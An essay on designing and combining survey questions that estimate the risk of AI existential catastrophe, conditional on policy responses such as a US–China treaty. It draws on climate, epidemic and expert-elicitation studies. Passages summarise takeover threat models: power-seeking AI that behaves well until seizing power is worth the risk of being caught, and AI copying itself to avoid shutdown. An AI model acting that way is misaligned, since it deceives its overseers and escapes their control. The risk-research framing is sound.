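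Suppose a forecaster thinks that a treaty between the United States and China is 30% likely. A question describes the treaty with eight details, such as its starting date and the number of inspectors. If each detail has an 80% chance of being right, given that there is a treaty and the earlier details are right, the chance of that exact treaty is 0.3 × 0.8⁸, or about 5%. The question is then about a world that will probably never exist, and a treaty with slightly fewer inspectors would not count.

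Detail also takes time. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) break a risk into many steps and ask experts about each step at about five levels of AI capability. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. The team found they had to give up some breadth to get this depth.

Murray and colleagues also give a reason for keeping some questions broad. Experts find a narrow step easier to estimate, but each may picture a different mechanism, so their combined answers may not describe any coherent situation. With a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, everyone estimates the same outcome, whatever route they imagine.

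That argument works for outcomes but not for conditions. Two experts who imagine different routes to a catastrophe are still estimating the same probability, because both routes count. But if the question assumes a treaty and each expert imagines a different one, they are estimating different probabilities.

Survey designers can decide which details to include by testing how much each one changes the answers. If pilot respondents raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 12% when told that a treaty has no inspectors, the question should mention inspection. If they give the same estimate for 50 inspectors as for 500, the question can leave out the number.

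### Fixing what people do and asking about the rest

Climate researchers often specify the result of human choices instead of the choices themselves. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, discuss a study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels under set scenarios of global warming. A 2019 study by Bamber and other colleagues used two paths, reaching 2°C and 5°C of warming by 2100, so glaciologists could answer without having an opinion about policies such as carbon taxes. The median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution was 26 cm on the cooler path and 51 cm on the hotter one.

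Elmar Kriegler and colleagues used ranges of warming, or "corridors", in a 2009 study of climate tipping points. They asked 43 scientists about five large changes, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest. From the answers, they calculated that the probability of triggering one or more of these changes was at least 16% for warming of 2 to 4°C above the level in 2000, and at least 56% for warming above 4°C. Actual warming is more likely to fall within a corridor than to follow an exact path, but two scientists given the same corridor may picture different amounts of warming, such as 2.5°C and 3.5°C.

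Researchers can also fix an earlier step in the causal chain. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* fixes emissions and uses a computer model to calculate the tipping risk. It uses nine temperature paths for each emissions scenario because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of gas will cause. Fixing the temperature instead would have removed that uncertainty from the answer.

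A question about AI can similarly be conditional on governments signing a treaty that limits AI training, or on developers staying within the limit. Suppose a respondent thinks developers are 60% likely to stay within the limit if the treaty is signed, and puts the risk at 5% if they do and 20% if they don't. The respondent would answer 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%, to the question about signing, and 5% to the question about staying within the limit. The 11% is more useful to a diplomat deciding whether to sign, and the 5% to an engineer who wants to know whether the limit is strict enough.

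People's behaviour in an epidemic is harder to summarise in one number. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. Its model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no control measures and people didn't change their behaviour on their own, which the team called unlikely. In the model, isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping older people apart from others roughly halved the deaths.

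The Imperial team's first scenario excluded both government orders and private caution. A scenario that excluded only government orders would have had fewer deaths, because frightened people stay at home anyway. Imperial College London's later *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* compared actual deaths with a model of Europe without interventions. If some people would have stayed at home without a lockdown, their caution accounts for part of the 3.1 million. The AI counterpart of private caution is the safety work that companies do without any new law.

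AI risk has no single measure like temperature that captures most of what matters about human choices, but Murray and colleagues do specify how capable the AI is. They ask, for example, how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain type of malware if a given coding task is the hardest its AI model can solve. The model must solve that task more than nine times in ten and usually fail at anything harder.

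The questions are much less precise about safeguards. The criminals have "full access" to the model, which leaves open whether it still refuses harmful requests. Experts also decide for themselves which existing defences would still work. This is reasonable for the next 12 months, the period the team had in mind, because defences won't change much in a year. But a model that can solve the hardest tasks might arrive later, when defenders also have better tools.

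SaferAI applied the method in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. The harder the task, the more they disagreed about how much AI would help attackers. This may be because they pictured different defences, or because a more capable AI is harder to imagine. The "baseline" in this work assumes that attackers make little or no use of AI, so it can't serve as an estimate of what would happen without new interventions.

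The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, named the safeguards in its study of AI and epidemics, so readers know which measures its 0.4% figure depends on.

### Three model questions

The wordings below cover the period to the end of 2030. A survey would print its definition of an existential catastrophe above each one. The first gives a no-new-intervention figure for laws and policies:

> Suppose that from 4 December 2026 to 31 December 2030, no government adds, strengthens, weakens or repeals any law or policy that affects AI. Laws already passed take effect on schedule, and regulators may use all their existing powers. Companies and researchers act as you expect under those rules. Suppose too that you learn nothing from this standstill about how dangerous AI is. What is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 31 December 2030?

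| Clause | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The two dates | Respondents freeze the laws of different years |
| "Adds, strengthens, weakens or repeals" | Some respondents allow for deregulation |
| "Laws already passed take effect on schedule" | Some leave out European rules due in 2027 and 2028 |
| "Regulators may use all the powers they have" | Some assume that regulators ignore a serious accident |
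| "Whatever you expect them to do" | Some freeze companies' safety work as well |
| "Tells you nothing about how dangerous AI is" | Some reason that governments did nothing because the danger proved small |

The all-things-considered question is shorter:

> What is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 31 December 2030? Answer for the world as you expect it to unfold. Allow for anything governments, companies, researchers or the public may do that could raise or lower the danger, and for how likely they are to do it. Give your own estimate, without moving it towards other people's.

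The question includes the words "how likely they are to do it" so that respondents neither ignore an uncertain treaty nor take it for granted. Someone who thinks a treaty is 30% likely, and that it would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, should answer 17%. The question also includes "smaller or larger" because governments may weaken rules or subsidise a race. It doesn't refer back to the first question, so half the respondents can see the two in reverse order.

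It also avoids the phrase "all things considered", which some respondents would take to mean "after weighing other people's opinions". The forum writer who estimated 17.42% after giving superforecasters 60% of the weight had an independent estimate of 42.22%, which is closer to what this question asks for. A year earlier, the writer had given superforecasters 80% of the weight. Using that weight would lower the 17.42% to about 9%, with no change in the writer's own view of AI or society.

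Deferring to good forecasters may well make an individual's estimate more accurate. But if a hundred respondents move towards the same well-known forecast, the survey's average mostly repeats that forecast. Researchers who want both independent and deferential estimates can ask for the independent ones first.

The third model question names a response:

> Suppose that on 31 December 2027 a treaty takes effect in which the United States and China ban AI training runs costing more than $100 million and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Neither country withdraws before the end of 2030. Use your own judgement about how well they obey the treaty and what everyone else does. What is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe between 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2030?

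This wording specifies who acts, when, what they ban and how they check compliance. It leaves the respondent to judge whether countries would obey, because one way a treaty can fail is that countries ignore it. The $100 million is only an example, and a real survey would need to say how to count the cost.

"Neither country withdraws" is a safer assumption to state than "the treaty is still in force at the end of 2030." No treaty can be in force after human extinction, so a literal-minded respondent would take the second wording to rule extinction out.

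The starting date creates a similar problem. If the treaty takes effect at the end of 2027, this question assumes humanity has survived until then, so it covers three years of risk while the first covers four. Suppose the risk is one percentage point a year with or without the treaty. Respondents would answer about 4% to the first question and 3% to this one, and the treaty would appear to remove a quarter of the risk even though it had no effect. For a fair comparison, the survey should also ask the first question about those same three years, assuming no catastrophe has happened before they begin.

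### Checking what respondents understood

Think-aloud pilots are the cheapest check, and they work best if testers describe the world they are picturing before they give a number. But six testers are too few. If one respondent in five misreads a clause, there is a 26% chance that none of the six will. With 15 testers, the chance falls to about 4%.

To test a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing their estimates, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This was only one expert, but survey designers could use the same method. An interviewer could read back a wrong summary, such as "so you assumed that companies stop all new safety work", and see whether the tester objects.

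A few test cases in the survey would show whether respondents understand the condition. For the first model question, they could say whether the scenario allows a company to fix a fault after customers complain (yes), a European rule to start in 2027 as planned (yes) and Congress to pass a new law after an accident (no). They would see the correct answers before giving a probability. This would take perhaps a minute, although mentioning an accident may make some people more worried.

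A follow-up question can then ask what they actually assumed:

> When you gave your probability, what did you assume governments would do about AI?
>
> - Nothing new
> - About what I really expect
> - More than I really expect
> - I didn't think about it

With the last option, people don't have to invent an assumption afterwards. The survey should not let respondents go back and change their probability, and its results should include averages both with and without those who misunderstood. Dropping them could bias the result if, for instance, the people who find it hardest to imagine a world without new laws are also the most optimistic about governments.

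Randomizing the order of the questions helps show whether people are merely giving a tidy pair of answers, and it can also reveal misunderstandings. People who have just answered the question about frozen laws can easily see that the all-things-considered question is different, while those who see the all-things-considered question first have only its wording to go on. If the average answer to the all-things-considered question is 22% when it comes first and 16% when it comes second, some of the people who saw it first may have left out society's response despite the instructions.

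A small panel can discuss its assumptions as well. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure named for its steps, "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and revise them privately. The organisers then combine the revised estimates. SaferAI used this procedure and asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. An expert who is unsure what a question means may widen the range to cover its possible meanings, and this would look the same as uncertainty about AI.

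Some evidence suggests that the discussion helps. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the procedure on questions about natural resources whose answers later became known. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, they report that discussing and revising estimates helped remove ambiguity in the wording and improved the judgements. The discussion doesn't have to produce agreement. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants tried to agree on what the terms meant but kept their scores anonymous to avoid pressure to conform.

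*The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* describes a process that started even earlier. Experts estimated how well African plants and animals survive under nine kinds of land use, so the questions also fixed what people do. Before anyone gave an estimate, the organisers held an hour-long online meeting to explain the task and hear objections to their draft groups of species, many of which they then revised. They also encouraged experts to comment beside each estimate on anything that could affect it.

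An AI panel could use such a meeting to agree on what the treaty in its question includes. If the organisers change the treaty after the first estimates, they can't tell whether an expert who moves from 10% to 6% was persuaded by the discussion or is answering a different question. Thousands of survey respondents can't hold these discussions, but the survey's designers could run a small panel first and use the wording it agrees on.

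### Asking for the policy instead

Yudkowsky's question asks for the minimum "necessary and sufficient" policy that would prevent extinction, leaving the respondent to specify what society does. The question needs no baseline and no prediction about politics, and a legislator could try to enact the answer. One reader of his thread supported the general idea with a story about two people whose argument over free speech made no progress until they discussed specific rules for social media and found that they agreed.

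The word "necessary" is a problem because, if either a treaty or a worldwide chip shortage would be enough, neither is necessary. One reader therefore suggested asking only for a minimal sufficient policy. Someone objected that several measures might be enough together even if none would be enough alone. The reply was that a combination of measures is also a policy. That seems right, but a respondent might not think of answering that way.

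The answer also depends on how much risk "prevent" allows. Forecaster A from the start of this report thinks a response would leave a 10% risk, and B thinks it would leave 5%. Only B would name that response as sufficient if "prevent" means a risk of no more than 5%, but both would if the limit is 10%. One reader compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France for the next 50 years. No policy could have guaranteed that, although some would have made an invasion much less likely.

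A more practical version would list several measures, from a reporting rule to a worldwide halt, and ask respondents for the least demanding one that would bring the risk below 1%. They could combine measures or answer "none of these". They might disagree about which measures are least demanding, since a strict law in one country may be easier to pass than a weak treaty among fifty.

Even this version can't replace a forecast. B and the third forecaster in that example disagree only about how likely society is to act. They would choose the same policy, although one puts the overall risk at 15% and the other at 45%.

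## How can the probability of a response be asked for and combined with the risk?

A forecast based on the treaty question above also needs estimates of how likely the treaty is and how high the risk would be without it. But "no treaty" covers everything from complete inaction to strict national laws, so it is better to sort the possible futures into a few levels of response and ask respondents how likely each level is and how high the risk would be under it.

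### Defining the levels

The levels must exclude one another, so that no future counts twice, and cover every case, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. Each level also needs a date and a test that somebody could apply on that date. A scale with three levels might look like this:

| Level | Test on 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Strong | The treaty between the United States and China described above is in force |
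| Moderate | No such treaty is in force, but a US federal law lets the government block the training or release of an AI model on safety grounds |
| None | Neither is in force |

If the United States has both the treaty and the law, the level is "strong", because "moderate" requires that there is no treaty. "None" means only that neither measure is in force, so the risk at this level is not the risk with no new interventions.

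Any scale will misplace some futures. A strict treaty between China and the European Union would count as "none" here, though it might do more good than the American law. The designers could add "or an equivalent measure", but then someone would have to decide what is equivalent. It is probably better to accept a few odd cases, as long as respondents think them unlikely.

The survey asks for the probability of each level, then for the risk of an existential catastrophe between 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2030 at each level. Multiplying each risk by the probability of its level and adding the results gives the overall risk for those three years:

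P(C) = P(C | none) P(none) + P(C | moderate) P(moderate) + P(C | strong) P(strong)

Respondents who know little about politics may give every level of response a similar probability. Splitting "moderate" into two levels could then raise its total probability without anyone changing their mind. One safeguard is to ask first for the chance of at least a moderate response, then for the chance that the response is strong if it is at least moderate.

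### When the parts and the whole disagree

Suppose a respondent gives these answers:

| Level | Probability | Risk at this level | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Moderate | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Strong | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 17.5% |

Earlier in the survey, the same respondent put the overall risk for the same period at 10%. Careless rounding can't explain the difference, because lowering each of the three risks by five points would still give a total of 12.5%.

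The respondent may have ignored the first row when giving the direct answer. With "none" ruled out and the other two levels equally likely, the total is exactly 10%. Or the three risks may be too high. Reducing each by about 43%, to roughly 17%, 9% and 3%, also gives 10%. The respondent might instead have moved the direct answer towards other people's forecasts, or simply not thought about it for long. The numbers fit all of these explanations, so the survey has to ask:

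> You put the overall risk at 10%. Your answers about the three levels combine to 17.5%. You may change the overall figure, any of the other answers, or nothing. If you change nothing, why do you think the two figures differ?

This wording doesn't treat either figure as the right one, but respondents can finish fastest by replacing 10% with 17.5%, since changing the parts means rethinking up to six numbers. To measure how much the displayed total influences people, the designers could show it to a random half of these respondents and tell the rest only that their answers don't fit together. If people who see the total settle on 17% and the others settle on 13%, seeing the total affects how people revise. The designers should keep everyone's original answers and publish results from before and after the revision.

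Repeating the question seems to achieve little. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people for the probability of each of three decisions, such as Theresa May calling an election within 30 days. Participants then estimated the decision's chance of success and the lowest chance at which the decision-maker would go ahead. About 30% of the first answers conflicted with these estimates. For example, a participant might think an election unlikely but put its chance of success above the minimum they thought May would accept. Participants then answered the original question again, and few of the conflicts disappeared.

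A survey can detect conflicting answers automatically, but some checks are too weak. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with linked questions about AI. The main survey checked that each forecaster's overall risk was larger than the probability of one event multiplied by the risk if that event happened. If it wasn't, the software prompted the forecaster to revise. In the example above, the largest contribution from a single level is 9%, so a direct answer of 10% would pass this check. A later exercise would have exposed the mismatch, because the team used scenarios that covered every possibility, made sure that their probabilities added up to 100%, and showed forecasters the overall risk that their answers implied.

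When several people answer, the result also depends on whether each person's answers are combined before averaging across people. Suppose one person puts the chance of no response at 10% and the risk without one at 10%, another puts both at 90%, and both think a response would remove all the risk. Their overall risks are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Averaging the probabilities and the risks separately gives 50% for each, which combine to only 25%. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the scenario probabilities and the risks separately. For a survey meant to show what its respondents believe, it is safer to combine each person's answers first.

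### "Before" as well as "whether"

A treaty that takes effect after AI has escaped human control comes too late to count as a response. The danger point is the moment after which a response can no longer prevent the catastrophe. Suppose a respondent thinks a treaty is 70% likely by the end of 2030, but only 40% likely to be in force by then and before the danger point. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the treaty comes in time and 30% if it comes late or never. The right weight is 40%, which gives an overall risk of 20%. Using the 70% would give 12.5%, because it treats late treaties as if they came in time.

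Asking for the probability of a response by several dates helps, because the chance that it arrives in time depends on when the danger point comes. A forecaster who shares the LEAP panel's expectations about government restrictions on releasing AI systems would give a restriction a 25% chance of arriving in time if the danger point comes in 2028, and a 75% chance if it comes in 2034.

That calculation treats the two dates as unrelated, but a treaty that limits training might postpone the danger point, and rapid progress might bring both dates forward. Asking directly whether the response will come first is therefore better than asking for two dates and combining them afterwards.

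Nobody can observe the danger point, so the question needs to use an observable event in its place. It could ask whether the treaty will take effect before an independent evaluator concludes that a leading AI model can copy itself and avoid being switched off. That conclusion might come too late, though. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that AI systems with dangerous goals may behave well long after companies deploy them, because seizing power openly isn't yet worth the risk of being caught.

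There may also be no single decisive moment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people handing over more and more decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back. In that case, researchers could ask respondents whether, on a given date, people will still be able to take those decisions back.

A catastrophe can also prevent a response. Suppose two governments are certain to bring a useless treaty into force halfway through a period unless a catastrophe happens first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% in each half. The only futures without the treaty are those with an early catastrophe, so the risk is 100% without the treaty and 10% with it. The treaty appears to reduce the risk greatly although it does nothing. This is one of several ways that conditional probabilities can mislead about effects.

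The three-level scale avoids this problem by fixing the level on one date and counting only the risk after it, so a separate question has to cover the risk before it. If the respondent puts the risk before the end of 2027 at 2% and the later risk at 17.5%, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.175, or about 19%. The drawback is that a treaty that takes effect in January 2028 counts as "none" or "moderate", so respondents have to allow for such late responses when they estimate the risk at those levels.

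### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

The closest test of this design is an experiment by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). Graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions. They answered some directly. For others, they gave probabilities conditional on a related event, and the researchers combined these into an answer. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers concluded that combining the parts cancelled some random error and made extreme answers more moderate.

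Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, had already worked out how random error in the parts carries over into the combined figure. The three-level example illustrates the principle. Suppose the respondent's three risks each have an independent random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the probabilities of the levels are exact. The error in the total is then

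5 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 3.1 points

If a gloomy mood raises all three risk estimates together, the errors don't cancel and the total is still off by five points. Errors in the probabilities of the response levels add to this. For example, moving ten points of probability from "strong" to "none" raises the total by 2.5 points.

Using more levels doesn't necessarily make an estimate more precise. Andradóttir and Bier found in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) that splitting a forecast into parts can help always, never, or only near the best number of parts, depending on how well people can judge the parts. For a survey about AI, three levels that respondents can picture are probably better than eight that they confuse with one another.

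Splitting a quantity into parts can make estimates of it much better or much worse. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave 280 people ten problems, either whole or divided into parts to be multiplied. People who directly estimated the number of American car accidents per year were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while those who worked from the parts were typically wrong by a factor of less than 2. But for the number of Argentine immigrants arriving each year, splitting increased the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. Splitting helped mostly with very large, unfamiliar numbers, and often increased the error elsewhere.

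Estimates of extinction can be very low, such as the sceptics' 0.12%. Splitting the risk into stages and multiplying their probabilities can let people work with more familiar numbers, since three successive chances of 1 in 10 make 1 in 1,000. Dividing the question by response level doesn't do this, because a sceptic still has to choose between numbers such as 0.05% and 0.2% at each level.

MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises splitting a question only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. The probability of a US law by the end of 2027 probably meets this condition. The risk of catastrophe given that law probably doesn't, because it is at least as hard to judge as the overall risk. Splitting the question may therefore do little for accuracy beyond cancelling some random error. The better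 reason to split it is to learn whether respondents disagree about AI or about politics.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system for AI forecasters in which one agent divides a question into one to five smaller questions. Other agents answer these without knowing the original question. The first agent then forecasts the original question, using their answers as additional input rather than combining them by a fixed formula.

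A survey of people could borrow the blind step by asking political scientists to estimate the probability of each response level without telling them that their answers will go into an estimate of extinction, so they couldn't adjust them to get a total they like. AI researchers could estimate the risks. Each group would answer questions closer to its own expertise, but the combined figure would be nobody's actual belief. The two groups might also assume different circumstances. For instance, the political scientists might expect a law only after a serious accident, while the AI researchers imagine the law passing without an accident.

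### Carlsmith's six premises

Estimates of the risk at each level of response are combined by averaging. Other estimates multiply the probabilities of a chain of conditions, which can obscure what they assume about society's response. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
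| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
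| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

None of the premises mentions a societal response, but the fourth and fifth depend on it. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures to serve as warnings first, so the fourth premise requires that people haven't responded to them adequately. Regulation and market pressure also give companies reasons to prevent failures as large as those in the fourth premise. The fifth premise is false if the world "gets its act together" after the damage. Carlsmith suggests that companies might recall products, legislators might pass laws and governments might sign agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. He adds that this response could fail because AI may improve too quickly, safe systems may cost more than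 risky ones, and countries may not coordinate.

The 5% therefore allows for a response, but the premises don't give the probability of that response or the risk without it. If nobody corrected anything, the fourth premise might be 85% likely and the fifth 70%, which would make the product of all six about 12%. Someone else could choose different numbers and get 7% or 15% without contradicting the six published probabilities. To recover the missing probability and risk, Carlsmith would have to estimate the fourth and fifth premises separately for each level of response.

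### Does multiplying many stages make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky and others have argued that estimates like Carlsmith's come out too low, an error Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Many people hesitate to give an uncertain claim a 95% probability. Someone who thinks each of six stages is 95% likely should arrive at 74%, but if caution leads them to write 80% each time, the product is 26%. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier stages have come true, and so rate the later ones too low. And the catastrophe might happen without one of the stages.

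Carlsmith discusses all three problems and accepts the last. Because a catastrophe could happen in other ways, he treats 5% as a lower bound and would add perhaps a percentage point or two. He responds to the objection as a whole by arguing that an estimate with few stages, or none, can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. He also restated it in terms of things going well. But he admits that these checks are weak protection, since he was already used to thinking with the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

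The objection doesn't apply in the same way to response levels. Their probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises another, and the total risk always lies between the lowest and highest risk in the table, which means that adding levels doesn't automatically lower it.

The caution that makes Carlsmith's kind of estimate too low can make the estimated risk too high if the survey splits the response itself into stages. Suppose a treaty helps only if governments sign it, do so in time, obey it and have chosen a strict enough limit. A respondent who believes each step is 95% likely, given the earlier ones, should put the chance of success at 81%. If the respondent cautiously writes 80% for each, the chance falls to 41%. With a risk of 5% if the treaty succeeds and 30% if it fails, the overall risk rises from about 10% to about 20%.

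Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every kind of AI catastrophe, because different factors matter on different paths. The effect of a response can also depend on the path. Better shutdown procedures might stop an AI that escapes its developers but do little about a government that uses obedient AI to seize power. If respondents have several paths in mind, the risk at each response level has to cover them all.

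### Failed responses as conditions

McCaslin and colleagues built failed responses into some of their conditions. They interviewed 24 people and turned the answers into 75 questions about events that might change forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. Two of the conditions combine a danger with a poor response:

- By 2050, AI kills more than a million people without any human intending it, and an expert panel then concludes that the global response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events.
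- By 2070, spending on computing power for AI is high, experts agree that making AI safe is very difficult, and political attention to safety is insufficient.

Sceptical superforecasters gave the first a 6% chance. On average, they thought it would multiply the risk of extinction by 23, although one strong opinion strongly influenced that average. For the second, the average multiplier was 1.3 among the superforecasters and 4.2 among experts worried about AI, only five of whom answered.

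These results can't show how much of the increase comes from the poor response, because a million deaths would raise most forecasters' estimates even if governments then reacted very well. To separate the effect of the response from that of the disaster, a survey could assume the disaster and then ask for the later risk at different levels of response. If a forecaster puts the later risk at 4% after an effective response and 12% after an ineffective one, the quality of the response accounts for a threefold difference.

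The expert panel in the first condition also judges whether the response worked, not what governments did. That judgment is useful for forecasting extinction, but less useful to a minister deciding which law to pass.

In the later exercise, superforecasters considered four events that could each happen or not, and estimated the probability of each of the 16 resulting scenarios and the risk in it. Seven superforecasters completed the exercise. McCaslin and colleagues didn't give it to the experts because it was so laborious. The average overall risk was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey several months earlier. Two forecasters had raised their estimates about fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. The increases may have come from news in those months or from thinking through the scenarios.

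### Should human choices get probabilities at all?

Climate researchers argued in *Nature* in 2001 about whether emissions scenarios should come with probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published a set of scenarios without saying how likely each one was. Its projections of warming by 2100 ran from 1.4 to 5.8°C. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected that officials couldn't plan without knowing whether 5.8°C was a serious prospect or a remote one. He argued that if experts didn't provide probabilities, readers with less knowledge would make up their own.

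Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated observations. Nobody can repeat the twenty-first century to count how often governments choose coal. Emissions also depend on population, technology and politics, which influence one another. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that assigning probabilities would replace honest uncertainty with invented expert opinion.

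Their point about repeated observations is weak in a survey about AI catastrophe, because nobody has observed repeated AI catastrophes either. If respondents are willing to put the risk under a treaty at 5%, the lack of repeated observations gives them little reason to refuse to say how likely the treaty is. Schneider's worry also applies strongly here, since respondents who aren't asked about politics will guess about it anyway.

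The danger of false precision is harder to dismiss, because a total of 17.5% looks like a measurement but depends on a guess about what two governments will do within about a year. Publishing the risk at each level of response beside the total lets readers replace that guess with their own. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of no response, a 30% chance of a moderate one and a 10% chance of a strong one can use the same three risks to get 23%. A minister deciding whether to sign the treaty can ignore the panel's estimate of whether it will happen and look at the risks.

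## Does the risk given a response show what the response would achieve?

The risks at each level can still mislead the minister. If a panel puts the risk at 5% with a treaty and 30% with no response, signing the treaty would not necessarily remove 25 percentage points of risk, because "the risk if there is a treaty" has two meanings. It can mean the risk a person should expect on learning that governments have signed one, which treats the signing as evidence about the world. It can also mean the risk if somebody brought the treaty about and left everything else alone. The difference between the panel's figures shows what signing would achieve only if the panel used the second meaning.

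The risk given a strong response may not show what the response would achieve, because governments are more likely to respond strongly when the danger is obvious. News of a strong response is therefore also evidence of danger.

### Hard worlds and easy worlds

Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard to control, AI systems misbehave often and frighten people, so a strong response is much more likely.

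| | Hard worlds | Easy worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strong response | 80% | 20% |
| Risk without a response | 60% | 5% |
| Risk with a response | 40% | 2% |

The response lowers the risk from 60% to 40% in hard worlds and from 5% to 2% in easy ones. But four-fifths of the futures in which it happens are hard, compared with one-fifth of those in which it doesn't. Someone who learns that the response has happened should therefore put the risk at 32.4% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 2%), compared with 16% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%) if they learn that it hasn't.

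If an outside intervention causes the response, the response is no evidence about which kind of world this is, so the two kinds remain equally likely. The risk is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21% with the response, and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5% without it.

| | Risk with a response | Risk without a response |
|---|---|---|
| Response as news | 32.4% | 16% |
| Response as a change | 21% | 32.5% |

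The effect of an intervention is how much the risk would change if the response were brought about from outside. Here, the response would reduce the risk by 11.5 points, although the news figures make it appear to double the risk.

Half of all futures contain a response, so the all-things-considered risk is 0.5 × 32.4% + 0.5 × 16%, or 24.2%. A respondent who takes a question about "no new intervention" literally could therefore answer 16%, and give 24.2% for the all-things-considered risk. These answers are coherent, but a survey team might think the respondent had mixed up the questions or expected governments to make things worse. A rule that excluded every no-new-intervention figure below the all-things-considered one would exclude these answers too.

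Only the news figures average to the overall risk. Averaging the change figures in the same way gives 26.75%, which is too high because it ignores that responses tend to come where they do the most good. Combining the risks at several response levels therefore requires the news reading, while a minister choosing a policy needs the change reading. If the minister could make a response ten percentage points more likely in both kinds of world, the risk would fall by 1.15 points. A minister who relied on the news figures would wrongly expect it to rise by 1.6 points.

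The bias can also exaggerate a response's effect. Perhaps cautious companies and cooperative governments make AI easier to control and treaties easier to sign. If responses come in 20% of hard worlds and 80% of easy ones, with the same risks as before, the news figures are 9.6% with a response and 49% without. The response then seems to reduce risk by 39 percentage points, but its effect is still 11.5 points. The link between vitamin D and mortality can mislead in the same way. According to the blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), people with high levels of the vitamin are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

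Van Rooij and Schulz, in *Generics and Alternatives*, use a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard. P(C | R) is the probability of C on observing R, and P(C | do(R)) is the probability of C if someone makes R happen. If B₁, B₂ and so on are the kinds of world there might be, then

P(C | R) = Σ P(C | Bᵢ and R) P(Bᵢ | R)

P(C | do(R)) = Σ P(C | Bᵢ and R) P(Bᵢ)

Both lines use the same risk for each kind of world and differ only in the weights. The second line is correct only if the kinds of world account for everything that affects both the response and the risk. If government competence affects both, for example, the list needs to separate hard worlds with competent governments from hard worlds with incompetent ones.

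### The asteroid comparison

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues against using numbers like these in government at all. A reader commenting on the essay raised a different problem: policymakers need to know what an intervention would cause, and p(doom) doesn't measure that.

The reader compared AI with asteroids. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to divert it. If they were sure to succeed, the risk would be about zero, but only if people prepared, so the low risk would not be a reason to skip preparing. The reader concluded that estimates of asteroid risk should leave human action out.

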